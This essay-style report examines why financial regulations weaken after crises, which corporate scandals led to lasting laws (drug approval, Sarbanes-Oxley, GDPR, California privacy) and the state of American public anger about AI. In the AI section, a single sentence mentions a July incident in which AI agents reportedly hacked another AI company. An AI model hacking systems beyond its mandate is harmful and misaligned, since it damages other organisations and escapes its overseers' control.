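Coffee (2018), in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, describes a "Regulatory Sine Curve". After a crisis, an enraged majority overcomes the industry and passes a strict law. Attention then moves elsewhere, and lobbyists dismantle the law piece by piece. Coffee traces this pattern back to 1720, when the shares of the South Sea Company collapsed and Parliament banned new joint-stock companies that lacked a royal charter.

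The economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. A bank that would save $50 million a year under a looser rule has good reason to hire lobbyists, while a taxpayer whose share of a future bailout might be a few dollars has no reason to act.

Coffee thinks Dodd-Frank weakened faster than the laws of the 1930s because voters hated bailouts but had no feelings about the law's contents, such as how large a bank should be before it faced stricter supervision. Looser rules also mean easier credit, which both parties like. Coffee saw less loosening in Europe, where no single election changes every government, but warned that it might come later. Britain has since abolished its bonus cap and relaxed its ring-fence, though only after leaving the EU.

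Romano criticises Congress not only for passing hasty, poorly informed laws after crises but also for often failing to revise them when their flaws appear, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Crisis-driven Financial Regulation* (2013). In *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, she calls the result a one-way ratchet, because each crisis adds rules and little removes them. She proposes sunset clauses, which would make crisis laws expire after a set period unless Congress renewed them.

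A sunset clause would force a review, but the industry could plan its lobbying around the deadline. If Dodd-Frank had expired after six years, Congress would have had to renew it in 2016, when Republicans, nearly all of whom had opposed it, controlled both chambers.

If Coffee is right, rules should be loosened when few voters are watching and in favour of whoever lobbies best, whether or not the rules were working. If Romano is right, the changes that succeed should be to provisions that experience has shown to be mistaken, and they should do little harm. Some changes fit Romano's account well. Coffee concedes that an audit requirement in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed after the accounting scandals of 2001 and 2002, cost small companies too much and that relaxing it made sense. But almost any loosening can be described as decay or correction after the fact, so the effects of a change matter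 more than which of these it is called.

### Who voted for the 2018 law?

The main test is the law that relaxed Dodd-Frank in May 2018. Dodd-Frank had required the Fed to apply stricter standards, including stress tests and rules on cash reserves, to every bank with at least $50 billion in assets. The new law raised the automatic threshold to $250 billion. It exempted banks with between $50 billion and $100 billion and let the Fed decide how strictly to treat those with between $100 billion and $250 billion. Coffee estimates that about two dozen banks escaped automatic supervision.

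The Senate passed the bill 67 to 31 and the House passed it 258 to 159. Republicans held only 51 Senate seats, so they needed Democrats to reach 60 votes. Seventeen members of the Democratic caucus in the Senate and 33 in the House voted for it. A year earlier, House Republicans had passed a much broader bill that would also have helped the largest banks, but Senate Democrats would not accept it.

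In *Local Dependence*, Roberts (2025) asks why so many Democrats agreed to the narrower version. The largest banks had the most money for lobbying, but smaller banks got most of the relief. Roberts argues that members of Congress represent places, some of which depend heavily on a few banks. Small banks lend to local firms that a distant bank might refuse because it doesn't know them. When a larger bank buys a small one and closes its branches, that lending can disappear for years.

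To test this, Roberts measured the share of deposits in each House district held by banks with less than $1 billion in assets. Democrats from districts with a larger share were more likely to vote for the bill, after accounting for ideology. Rick Nolan, whose rural Minnesota district had one of the highest shares, voted yes.

Jobs at the headquarters of regional banks also mattered, but only for members who had received donations from banks. Regions Bank, for instance, was the largest private employer in the Birmingham area of Alabama. Roberts suggests that donations helped bankers get meetings where they could warn that the jobs might leave. The threat was doubtful, since no bank with more than $50 billion in assets sold itself to a larger one between 2010 and 2018.

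A Senate aide told Roberts that support for the bill was "always more about the economic significance of the bank" to the senator's area. Aides have an obvious reason to prefer this explanation to donations, and Roberts's interviews are still preliminary. But Democrats in closely contested districts were also somewhat more likely to vote yes, which suggests they did not expect voters to punish them. In 2010 the senators facing re-election had been the keenest to cap the size of the largest banks, so voters' hostility to Wall Street apparently did not extend to local banks.

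Roberts presents the law as a problem for Culpepper's theory of quiet politics, because Donald Trump had campaigned against Dodd-Frank and Senator Elizabeth Warren publicly attacked Democrats who supported the bill. But Lake's polling that year found that most voters had no clear idea what Dodd-Frank was. The public was not following the politicians' argument, so the vote is a poor test of what happens when voters pay attention.

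### What did donations buy?

Ferguson, Jorgensen and Chen (2020), in *How Much Can the U.S. Congress Resist Political Money?*, give donations a larger role. They studied five House votes on weakening financial regulation from October 2013 to January 2015, before the 2018 law. Their main analysis covers only Democrats who had voted for Dodd-Frank in 2010. These members' beliefs and districts had changed little, so the researchers could look for other reasons for switching.

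Each $100,000 that a member received from the financial industry was associated with 13.9% higher odds of siding with the banks. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. For a Democrat with a 15% chance of switching, about the average across the five votes, an extra $100,000 would raise that chance to about 17%, and an extra $300,000 to about 21%. The effect on one member is modest, but it could decide a close vote.

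Democrats who were about to leave Congress were almost three times as likely as other Democrats to side with the banks. Ferguson and colleagues suspect some were trying to impress future employers. Unlike Igan and Mishra, they found no significant effect from lobbyists who had once worked for a member.

The study can't rule out that financial firms gave more to Democrats who were already beginning to agree with them. The subject of a bill mattered far more than the donations. In October 2013, 36 of 120 Democrats broke with their party to weaken the rule on banks' swaps. Four months later, only 3 of 121 did so on a bill to weaken the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Dodd-Frank had created. The study used the same donation totals for both votes, so donations cannot explain the difference. Members may have found it harder to defend a vote against an agency that protected borrowers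 than a vote on derivatives, which few of their constituents understood.

### Would the old rules have saved Silicon Valley Bank?

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, asked Congress in 2015 to raise the $50 billion threshold. Its assets passed $50 billion in 2017 and roughly quadrupled over the next five years. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds when interest rates were very low. These bonds were safe from default but would lose value if rates rose. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5% a year is worth about $80 for every $100 invested if new bonds pay 4%.

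More than 90% of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were above the insurance limit, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. On March 8, 2023, the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales. The next day customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, and regulators closed the bank on March 10.

The Fed published a review that April, led by Michael Barr. He mainly blamed the bank's managers, and then Fed supervisors who had been slow to see the danger and slow to act once they saw it. The bank had 31 unresolved warnings from supervisors when it failed. Barr also concluded that the 2018 law, the looser rules the Fed wrote under it in 2019, and pressure on examiners to be less assertive had all weakened supervision.

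The review's best evidence concerned a rule that requires banks to hold enough easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. Silicon Valley Bank was exempt, but under the rules before 2019 it would have been about 9% short of the required amount in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023. The old rule would therefore have been binding, because the bank would have had to change its behaviour to comply.

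Roberts's further claim that the original Dodd-Frank rules would probably have prevented the bank failures of 2023 is harder to support. Long-term government bonds count as easily sold assets, so Silicon Valley Bank could have met the liquidity requirement by holding more of the bonds that were losing value. The requirement was also designed for a month of withdrawals and might have failed against a run that took a quarter of deposits in a day. The Fed's 2022 stress test assumed that interest rates would stay low, so it would not have revealed the bank's exposure to rising rates. Randal Quarles, who led the Fed's 2019 changes, rejected Barr's claim that they contributed to the failure.

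But stricter supervision would have started years earlier, when the bank was much smaller and could have sold its bonds without large losses. The old rules would probably have made the failure less likely or less costly, but nobody can show that they would have prevented it. Congress is also only partly responsible for removing them, because the 2018 law let the Fed keep strict standards for banks with more than $100 billion in assets.

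Romano's account explains why the threshold rose, but Coffee's better explains why it rose so far. Coffee agrees that $50 billion was probably too low. So did Barney Frank, one of the two legislators the act is named after, though he was by then a director of Signature Bank, which failed two days after Silicon Valley Bank. But Coffee warned in 2018 that $250 billion might be too high, noting that Countrywide, the mortgage lender at the centre of the subprime boom, had fallen between the old and new thresholds.

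According to the aides Roberts interviewed, senators mostly wanted to know whether the new threshold would help banks in their own states. If Congress had only been correcting a mistake, it would probably have asked which mid-sized banks were fragile, perhaps by checking how much they relied on uninsured deposits.

The bank failures of 2023 did not lead to another round of strict laws. Congress left the threshold at $250 billion, and the banks defeated Barr's plan for higher capital requirements. Regulators had protected every depositor within days and charged the cost to the banking industry, so most voters lost nothing and had little to be angry about.

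### The consumer bureau

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau writes and enforces rules on mortgages, credit cards and other loans to households. Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, proposed it in 2007, a year before the crisis. It was one of the ready-made ideas that Romano criticises Congress for adopting under pressure. But the proposal at least addressed a real gap, since several agencies had shared responsibility for protecting borrowers and it was not the main job of any of them.

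Unions, consumer groups and civil rights organisations campaigned for the bureau through the coalition Americans for Financial Reform. Its supporters in Congress weakened the opposition by letting banks with up to $10 billion in assets keep their existing examiners and by exempting most car dealers. This fits Kus's view that divisions within the industry made the bureau possible.

Congress gave the bureau funding that did not depend on annual votes. Its director asks the Fed for the money the bureau needs, up to a cap that Congress set at 12% of the Fed's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation. In 2014, only three of the Democrats in Ferguson's study supported the bill that would have ended this arrangement. Payday lenders later challenged the arrangement in court, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 2024.

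By 2018 Coffee thought the Trump administration had put the bureau in a "deep freeze". Its acting director, Mick Mulvaney, had once called it a "sick, sad joke". But the bureau became active again in 2021 under a new president, so Coffee's curve doesn't fit the bureau well. Its strictness has changed more with the party in the White House than with the public's memory of the crisis.

The second Trump administration has gone much further. It first tried to dismiss up to 90% of the staff, and in July 2025 Congress cut the cap on funding to 6.5%. The administration then argued that the bureau could not draw any money while the Fed was making losses. Courts have blocked most of this so far. In June, judges refused to allow an immediate staff cut of about two-thirds (Reuters, 2026). Law360's *DC Circ. Sends CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court* puts the same cut at about half of the remaining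 workforce, so the two reports may be using different baselines.

In July the bureau and its union agreed to suspend the layoffs until the Senate confirms a permanent director (Berry 2026, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*). In September a federal judge ruled that the attempt to stop the bureau's funding was unlawful and unconstitutional. Two other judges had reached similar decisions (Berry 2026, *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*).

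The bureau therefore still has staff, money and legal powers in late 2026, though it is much less certain that it still constrains lenders. A court can stop the government from closing an agency, but it can't easily make the agency's leaders open investigations. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2020, the president has been able to dismiss the bureau's director at any time, so the independent income that protected the bureau well from a hostile Congress was a weak defence against a hostile president.

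Coffee proposes a permanent watchdog outside the ordinary agencies, funded by the industry. The president would appoint the first members, perhaps people like Paul Volcker and Barney Frank, and they would choose their own successors. They would comment publicly on every change to the rules and might be able to delay one for up to a year. This would give regulators a well-informed critic to counter the banks. But Congress could abolish the watchdog, and the Supreme Court might object to a body that the president could not control.

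### Which features helped a limit last?

The table compares eight limits on five features that might help a limit survive.

| Limit | Simple? | International agreement? | Depended on later rules? | Agency with its own income? | Organised defenders? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass-Steagall Act | Yes | No | Little | Yes | Securities firms | Lasted 66 years |
| Capital rules | No | Yes | Yes, mostly finished by 2013 | Yes | Few | In force, being loosened |
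| EU bonus cap | Yes | Within the EU | Little | Varies | Few | In force in the EU, abolished in Britain |
| Volcker rule | No | No | Yes, finished in 2013 | Three of five | A few small groups | In force, weaker |
| Consumer bureau | No | No | Yes | Yes | Consumer groups, unions | In law, much weaker |
| Supervision from $50 billion | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Few | Threshold raised in 2018 |
| Rule on banks' swaps | No | No | Partly | Yes | Few | Mostly repealed before it applied |
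| Joint rule on pay | No | No | Yes, never finished | Five of six | Few | Never in force |

Eight cases are too few to measure the effect of each feature, but they show some patterns. Simplicity helps less than one might expect. The capital rules are extremely complicated and have lasted, while Congress weakened the simple $50 billion threshold by changing one number. A short law does offer fewer places to hide an exemption, and Romano's *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* contrasts the 37 pages of the 1933 banking law with the 848 pages of Dodd-Frank.

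International agreement helps limits last because a government that loosens a shared rule has to explain itself to the other governments. Britain kept the bonus cap for as long as it was in the EU. But the agreement has to be binding. The Basel standards are not, and the United States has still not adopted the last part of them.

A limit that depends on later rules is most vulnerable before regulators finish writing them. Opponents of the pay rule needed only one of six agencies to do nothing. Once a rule is final, the slow rulemaking process helps protect it, because an agency that wants to weaken the rule must go through that process again. This is one reason the Volcker rule has been weakened but still exists.

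Having its own income can keep an agency operating. California's voters provided a similar protection in 2020 when they guaranteed a minimum budget for the state's new privacy regulator. But such income does not distinguish the limits that lasted from those that did not, since five of the six agencies responsible for the failed pay rule had it.

The best defenders of a limit are people who make money from it. Glass-Steagall kept commercial banks out of the securities business, and Ferguson and colleagues describe how investment banks fought for decades to preserve that barrier. In 1996 their trade association changed sides, and three years later Congress repealed the barrier. By then the Fed had used small exemptions to let banks into so much of the business that the law no longer gave securities firms much protection, so they had little reason to defend it. None of the limits adopted after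 2008 had such a wealthy group behind it, though Barclays has defended Britain's ring-fence.

### Did the limits that interested the public last?

The limits aimed at what most angered the public mostly failed. Americans were angriest about bailouts and bonuses, yet the pay rule never took effect and the Senate rejected a cap on the size of banks. The capital rules, which few voters followed, have lasted. Israel's limit on bankers' pay is the clearest example of a popular limit that is still in force. It was simple and hardly depended on later rules.

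The public's dislike of particular firms seems to have outlasted its interest in particular rules. In 2018 Democrats were willing to help banks in their own districts but not JPMorgan Chase or Goldman Sachs. So hostility to Wall Street did not protect the rules for Silicon Valley Bank, which few voters had heard of until it failed.

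## Have scandals in other industries led to binding rules?

Scandals over a sleeping pill, false company accounts and the handling of personal data led to strict laws that are still in force. Others, including the collapse of a cryptocurrency exchange and the largest oil spill in American waters, led to weak rules or none. In *Billionaire Backlash* (2026), Culpepper and Lee argue that a scandal is most likely to produce a law if voters are not already split by party over the issue, they agree on what caused the scandal, a bill is already under consideration, and a persistent advocate is pushing for it.

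### Thalidomide and the drug law of 1962

In 1959 Estes Kefauver, a Democratic senator from Tennessee, began hearings on the drug industry, mainly because he thought its prices were too high. According to MDedge, his draft bill would have refused a patent for a modified drug unless it worked significantly better than the original. It would also have let competitors sell any patented drug after three years if they paid royalties. The industry fought the bill, which was losing momentum by the summer of 1962.

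The thalidomide disaster revived Kefauver's bill. Doctors in many countries had recommended thalidomide, a sleeping pill, for morning sickness, and it caused severe malformations in more than 10,000 babies. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved it, because FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept asking the manufacturer for better evidence of safety. But the manufacturer had already given doctors more than 2.5 million tablets for unregulated trials on about 20,000 Americans, according to Tantibanchachai, in *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. Kefauver alerted the press in July, and in October both houses of Congress unanimously passed a rewritten bill. According to the introduction to an FDA oral history, there would probably have been no law without thalidomide.

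The new law made manufacturers prove that a drug worked before they could sell it, whereas the 1938 law had required only that it be safe. Companies also had to send the FDA their plans for human trials, and they could no longer start selling a drug just because the agency had not objected in time. Congress deleted most of Kefauver's proposals on prices, although his campaign had begun as one against expensive drugs.

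Thalidomide was an effective sedative, so a rule requiring proof of effectiveness would not have stopped it. Only the new controls on trials dealt with what had shocked Americans. Kefauver had proposed the effectiveness rule before most Americans had heard of thalidomide, which fits Romano's account of how Congress legislates after a crisis.

The effectiveness rule nevertheless changed the industry. The FDA applied it to drugs already on the market and by 1984 had found 1,051 of about 3,400 products ineffective. Approvals of new drugs fell from an average of 46.2 a year before the law to 15.7 in the decade after it, though economists disagree about how much of the fall the law caused. Critics said the law kept useful drugs from patients and raised prices, which Kefauver had wanted to lower.

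The law passes all four tests for a binding constraint and has lasted for more than sixty years, but the FDA has considerable freedom in applying it. For decades the agency normally expected two convincing trials. *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the agency's leaders announced in February 2026 that one would usually be enough, and that former senior officials criticised how those leaders had developed the policy. Under draft guidance issued in June, companies would need to support the single trial with other evidence, such as results from similar drugs (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness*, 2026). The law already allowed this, and the FDA had approved many drugs that way, but as an exception.

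### Enron, WorldCom and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Enron, an energy trading company, hid its debts and went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts while earning large consulting fees from the company. In response, the House of Representatives voted 334 to 90 for a mild bill to ban auditors from selling some kinds of consulting to their clients.

Paul Sarbanes, a Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, drafted a stricter bill. His colleague Jon Corzine did not expect any bill to reach the president that year because of "stalling tactics and intense corporate lobbying", according to Accounting Today's *The Short, Unhappy Life of Accounting Reform*. The committee approved Sarbanes's bill on June 18, 2002. A week later WorldCom, a telecommunications company, disclosed an even larger accounting fraud. The Senate passed the bill 97 to 0 on July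 15 and the final version 99 to 0 on July 25. Michael Oxley, who had sponsored the House bill, complained that "summary executions would get about 85 votes in the Senate right now".

That remark comes from the SEC Historical Society's *Wrestling with Reform*, which concludes that Enron alone would probably have led only to something like the House bill. It attributes the stronger law to WorldCom, falling share prices and the approaching elections. On this account, one famous scandal was not enough to produce the stronger law, even with a bill ready.

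The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created a board to inspect auditors, who had largely regulated themselves, and barred them from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audited. It also required chief executives to certify their companies' accounts and outside auditors to check the internal controls meant to prevent errors and fraud.

The board still sets standards. Its new rules on quality control at audit firms were due to take effect on December 15, 2026 (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*). The board had eased them in September (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000 quality control standard*).

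The check on internal controls is in more danger. The Securities and Exchange Commission's May 2026 proposal to exempt most companies from votes on executives' pay would also exempt about 1,596 companies from this check, roughly 60% of those now covered, according to Foley & Lardner's *SEC Proposes Reforms to Filer Status Categories and Expanded Disclosure Accommodations*. Georgiev objects that Congress intended lighter rules as temporary help for young companies, whereas the proposal would apply them permanently to any company that stays below the new size threshold.

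Accounting firms are trying to protect more than $400 million in fees that they could lose under the proposal (Umesh, 2026, *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk*). Congress passed the act partly to discipline auditors, but the act also gave them profitable work, so they now have a reason to defend it. Securities firms once had a similar reason to defend the Glass-Steagall Act.

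### Snowden's disclosures in Europe and the United States

In January 2012 Viviane Reding, the EU's justice commissioner, proposed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which limits how companies collect and use personal data. American technology companies lobbied hard against it. The member of the European Parliament steering the bill told Le Monde that Parliament had received more than 3,000 amendments by June 2, 2013, and that 80% of them came from outside the EU. Prospect's *A right good scandal* (2026) describes the bill at that point as apparently "dead in the water".

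Four days later, newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents showed that the agency was obtaining people's data from large American technology companies. Reding presented the GDPR as Europe's answer, and in March 2014 the Parliament passed its version with only ten votes against. The regulation took effect in May 2018 and allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue.

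The GDPR applies to the companies that handled the data but not to the intelligence agencies that also caused the anger. Much of its effect on those companies has come from years of litigation by Max Schrems, an Austrian campaigner. According to Simon, in *In wake of public outrage, professor sees hope for democracy*, Schrems was a law student visiting California when he heard a Facebook lawyer speak and realised how much the company knew about people. During his litigation, the EU's highest court struck down two successive agreements on sending Europeans' data to the United States. In 2023 the Irish regulator fined Facebook's parent company, Meta, €1.2 billion for continuing such transfers.

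The GDPR has forced companies to change what they do, so it passes the third test as well as the first. It has also lasted, though in November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing parts of it.

The same disclosures did not lead to a privacy law for companies in the United States. Culpepper told Grossmann that officials in the Obama administration were discussing privacy in 2013 but had no bill before Congress. The government was also in an awkward position because it ran the agency that had been spying. By the time the officials had a draft, Penny Pritzker, the commerce secretary, was trying to repair relations with technology companies and insisted on consulting them. Privacy campaigners rejected the resulting bill because it relied so heavily on self-regulation, the companies did not want any law, and Congress never passed it.

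In 2022 a House committee approved a stronger bill with support from both parties, but the full House never voted on it. One obstacle was preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Californian politicians did not want Congress to replace their state's privacy law with a weaker one.

### How California's voters locked in a privacy law

California has a consumer privacy law because of Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer. He was preparing a privacy ballot measure when news broke in March 2018 that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. State legislators now expected the measure to pass, and they offered to pass a similar law themselves if he withdrew it. He agreed.

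The legislators preferred their own law because they could change it later. Companies soon began lobbying for amendments to weaken it. Mactaggart responded with a second ballot measure, more than fifty pages long, which 56% of voters approved in November 2020.

Under California's constitution, legislators cannot change a law passed by ballot measure without voters' approval, unless the measure itself allows it. Mactaggart's measure allows amendments by a simple majority in each house, but only if they further its purposes and do not weaken consumers' privacy. Legislators could therefore extend the right of deletion to more kinds of data, but if they let advertisers ignore requests to delete data, someone could sue and a judge could strike down the change.

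This makes the law easier to strengthen than to weaken. Dodd-Frank had no such protection, so Congress could raise its $50 billion threshold by an ordinary vote. But the state's privacy agency still writes the detailed regulations, and in 2025 it narrowed its draft rules on automated decisions after businesses objected. Congress could also override the law, because a state ballot measure can't prevent that.

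Companies could also limit the law's influence outside California. Carmakers had often sold cars across the country that met the state's strict emissions standard, and technology companies did not want its privacy law to become a national standard in the same way. According to Culpepper, Amazon wrote a weaker bill and gave it to a Virginia legislator, and the state passed it. Companies then promoted similar laws elsewhere. About twenty states now have privacy laws. Culpepper considers California's by far the strongest and Utah's and Iowa's the weakest.

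### FTX and the disagreement over what went wrong

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed in November 2022 after its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, used customers' money to cover losses at his own trading firm. According to Culpepper and Lee's theory, this scandal should have led to regulation. More than 70% of the Americans they surveyed said they knew little about cryptocurrency, so few of them could have had firm opinions about it, and Democrats and Republicans overwhelmingly agreed that Bankman-Fried was guilty of fraud.

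But Democrats and Republicans disagreed about why the fraud had happened. Soon after FTX collapsed, 31% of Democrats blamed a lack of regulation, compared with 14% of Republicans. The gap was wider among people who had first heard the news from outlets on their own side. Of these, 42% of Democrats and 12% of Republicans blamed a lack of regulation. Right-leaning outlets emphasised Bankman-Fried's dishonesty and his donations to Democrats. For people who thought one man's dishonesty had caused the losses, the remedy was to send him to prison, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in 2024.

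The scandal also discredited an existing Senate bill that would have put much of the industry under a small regulator. Bankman-Fried had lobbied for the bill, and few legislators wanted to be associated with it after his arrest. In July 2025 Congress passed a law on stablecoins, digital tokens whose value is tied to a currency such as the dollar, but much of the industry had asked for it.

### ExxonMobil and an issue already divided by party

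In 2015 Inside Climate News revealed that Exxon's scientists had been modelling global warming accurately since the late 1970s. Yet the company had spent years publicly emphasising doubts about climate science. Exxon had misled people about a far greater danger than Goldman Sachs had, but the revelation had no visible effect on American climate policy.

In 2023 Culpepper and Lee surveyed 36,000 people in Britain, France, Germany and the United States and gave some of them an article about the scandal. The Europeans who read it wanted more climate regulation and said the issue mattered more to them personally. American Democrats also wanted more regulation, but Republicans did not change their minds, and neither group said the issue mattered more to them.

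Culpepper gives two reasons. By 2015 climate change was one of the issues that most divided the American parties, so people already knew what their side thought. Americans also started out less angry at oil companies than Europeans did. Americans held typical opinions on climate change but were exceptionally sure that they understood the subject. Culpepper does not claim that the revelations caused Europe's stricter climate laws.

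### Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed eleven workers, and oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days while television showed the leak live. The accident happened a week before the Goldman Sachs hearing, so the same Congress faced a public angry about both the spill and Wall Street. BP, the oil company that owned the well, stopped the flow on July 15, the day the Senate gave Dodd-Frank its final approval.

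The bank bill had already passed the House when Goldman's executives testified, but no comparable drilling bill was moving through Congress when the rig exploded. At the end of July the House voted 209 to 193 to remove a $75 million limit on what a company must pay for spill damage, not counting cleanup costs. The Senate never voted on the bill. Offshore drilling had also been a partisan issue since the 2008 election, when Republicans campaigned to expand it.

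Regulators did more than Congress. They temporarily stopped deepwater drilling, abolished the agency that had both promoted and policed it, and wrote stricter rules on well design. In 2016 they added a detailed rule on blowout preventers, the valves meant to seal a well in an emergency. The next administration loosened that rule in 2019, and the one after that restored some of the requirements in 2023. Companies had to change their equipment and procedures, so the rules passed the third test. But the rules rested on an agency's decisions rather than a new statute, so each administration could rewrite them without Congress.

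### Do Culpepper and Lee's conditions explain the outcomes?

The table applies the four conditions to these cases. Some of the entries are matters of judgement.

| Scandal | Already divided by party? | Agreement on the cause? | Bill moving? | Persistent advocate? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide | No | Yes | Yes | Kefauver | Strict law |
| Enron and WorldCom | Somewhat | Mostly | Yes | Sarbanes | Strict law |
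| Snowden, in the EU | No | Yes | Yes | Reding, Schrems | Strict law |
| Cambridge Analytica, in California | No | Yes | Yes, a ballot measure | Mactaggart | Strict law |
| Snowden, in the United States | No | Partly | No | A few officials | No general law |
| FTX | Little | No | Yes, but discredited | None prominent | No strict law |
| ExxonMobil, in the United States | Yes | No | No | Senator Whitehouse | No law |
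| Deepwater Horizon | Yes | Mostly | No | None prominent | Agency rules, later loosened |

The clearest difference between the successes and the failures is that the successes had a proposal that was already moving and that the scandal did not discredit. This may be partly because such a bill already has support. The EU would probably have passed some data protection law without Snowden, and Congress some accounting law without WorldCom. In both cases the scandal mainly affected how strict the law was. The 1962 drug law is stronger evidence that a scandal can rescue a bill that would otherwise have failed.

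Binding rules seem to require a persistent advocate more often than an advocate alone is enough to secure them. Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democratic senator from Rhode Island, has given about 300 speeches urging the Senate to act on climate change, but he has not overcome the division between the parties.

Agreement about the cause is the least useful condition for making predictions, because nobody can know how people will explain a scandal before it happens. Polls can measure party division in advance, and anyone can check whether a bill is moving. Before FTX collapsed, someone who believed the theory would have had good reason to expect strict regulation. The theory can explain why that regulation didn't follow only by adding something observed afterwards.

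### The scandals that nobody studies

The larger weakness is that researchers tend to study famous scandals, and a scandal is more likely to become famous if it leads to a law. Suppose 200 corporate scandals made national news over several decades and eight produced strict laws. In a book about those eight and four other well-known scandals that produced none, two-thirds of the scandals would have led to strict laws, although the true rate was 4%.

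Food safety shows how a success can hide earlier failures. Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* (1906), about Chicago's meatpacking plants, halved American beef sales, and Congress passed food safety laws within months. Lee told Simon that about 200 earlier bills had failed. In 1898, American soldiers' complaints of being fed rotten meat had led to a public inquiry but no law.

Lee largely accepts the objection. He told Grossmann that if one pooled every scandal, the average effect "might not be that big and it might not be that positive". He studies the exceptions because they show how reform is possible, even if it is unlikely. Comparing successes with failures can suggest which conditions matter, but it can't show how likely the next scandal is to produce a law. To estimate that, researchers would have to list scandals from news coverage without knowing what followed, and then count how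 many led to laws. They would also need to count strict rules that no scandal produced.

Lee adds that each time companies escape reform, public resentment grows, making a larger reform more likely after the next scandal. This claim is hard to test, because any failure to reform an industry can count as preparation for a later success.

Scandals may also be losing their power. *Prospect* notes that the most convincing examples in the book are at least ten years old, and that partisan media have since made it harder for people to agree on what a scandal means. Karpf, in *Book Review*, adds that very rich people now own many of the outlets that would have to publicise a scandal. The family of Larry Ellison, the founder of Oracle, controls CBS, whose programme *60 Minutes* has exposed many corporate scandals.

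The Cambridge Analytica scandal is a somewhat newer case that led to binding rules. Culpepper says it also helped Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, win two major laws on technology companies, the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act. None of these laws came from Congress, and Dodd-Frank is the most recent US federal law among the cases that Culpepper and Lee present as successes.

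## What angers people about AI, and what has that anger stopped?

Most Americans think AI is developing too quickly and want more regulation of it, but only about a fifth count AI among the five issues that most need the government's attention. Job losses are the most widely shared fear. The anger has had its clearest effect on data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. People who live nearby object mainly to the centers' use of water and electricity. Local opposition blocked or delayed projects worth nearly $200 billion in the first half of 2026. This opposition has cost the industry money but has probably done little to make AI models safer.

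### Disliking AI, being angry and voting on it

Most American adults already thought in early 2026 that AI was moving too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% held this view in February. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports nearly the same result, 64% of 2,140 adults, from a late September poll by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago.

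Overall judgements of AI have become harsher. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 39% of adults think AI does more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025, while 9% think it does more good than harm. Most of the others think it does equal amounts of both. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports an October poll in which 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good. The two polls are closer than they look, because nearly everyone in the October poll chose a side, while about half of Gallup's respondents did not.

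These surveys measure worry, dislike and distrust more than anger. In September 2008, 61% of Americans told Pew that the bank rescue plan made them angry. The nearest figure for AI comes from Navigator Research, a Democratic-aligned polling project. Its *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 40% of respondents were more anxious than hopeful about AI, 27% more hopeful, and 26% equally both. Anxiety may not have the same political effect as anger. Culpepper's experiments linked support for regulation to anger in particular, and people can be anxious about AI without blaming anyone for it.

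Many people seem to blame the leaders of AI companies. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that 74% of the 1,202 adults Quinnipiac University surveyed in late September said they did not trust those leaders. A few people have turned to violence. Entrepreneur's *Americans Are Furiously Rebelling Against AI* (2026) mentions Molotov cocktails thrown at chief executives' homes and bullets fired at local councillors' doors.

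Far fewer people treat AI as a priority. Navigator asked respondents to choose five issues for the president and Congress to focus on. The share choosing AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August, 16% in September and 21% in October. That put AI level with crime and taxes, but far behind the cost of living at 61%. The increase since August followed calls from AI industry leaders for a slowdown and a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. It also came during an election campaign, so it may not last.

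AI looked even less important to voters in another September poll. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported that AI came last of 13 issues that 1,502 registered voters said they cared about. The poll was for a new group launched by Alex Bores, whose unsuccessful run for Congress the AI industry had opposed. The group had no obvious reason to want such a low ranking, which makes the result more believable.

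Support for government review of AI is broad, but few voters are likely to decide their vote on it. Voters of both parties strongly supported a federal AI agency and a government-designed test for developers, according to *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* (Baeza Garcia, July 2026). In the Quinnipiac poll, 81% said safety should come before innovation, but 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China, and it is unclear which they would choose if they had to. When Navigator asked people to pick the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, 48% chose independent experts, 33% a new federal agency and 21% the AI companies.

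### Which fears are strongest?

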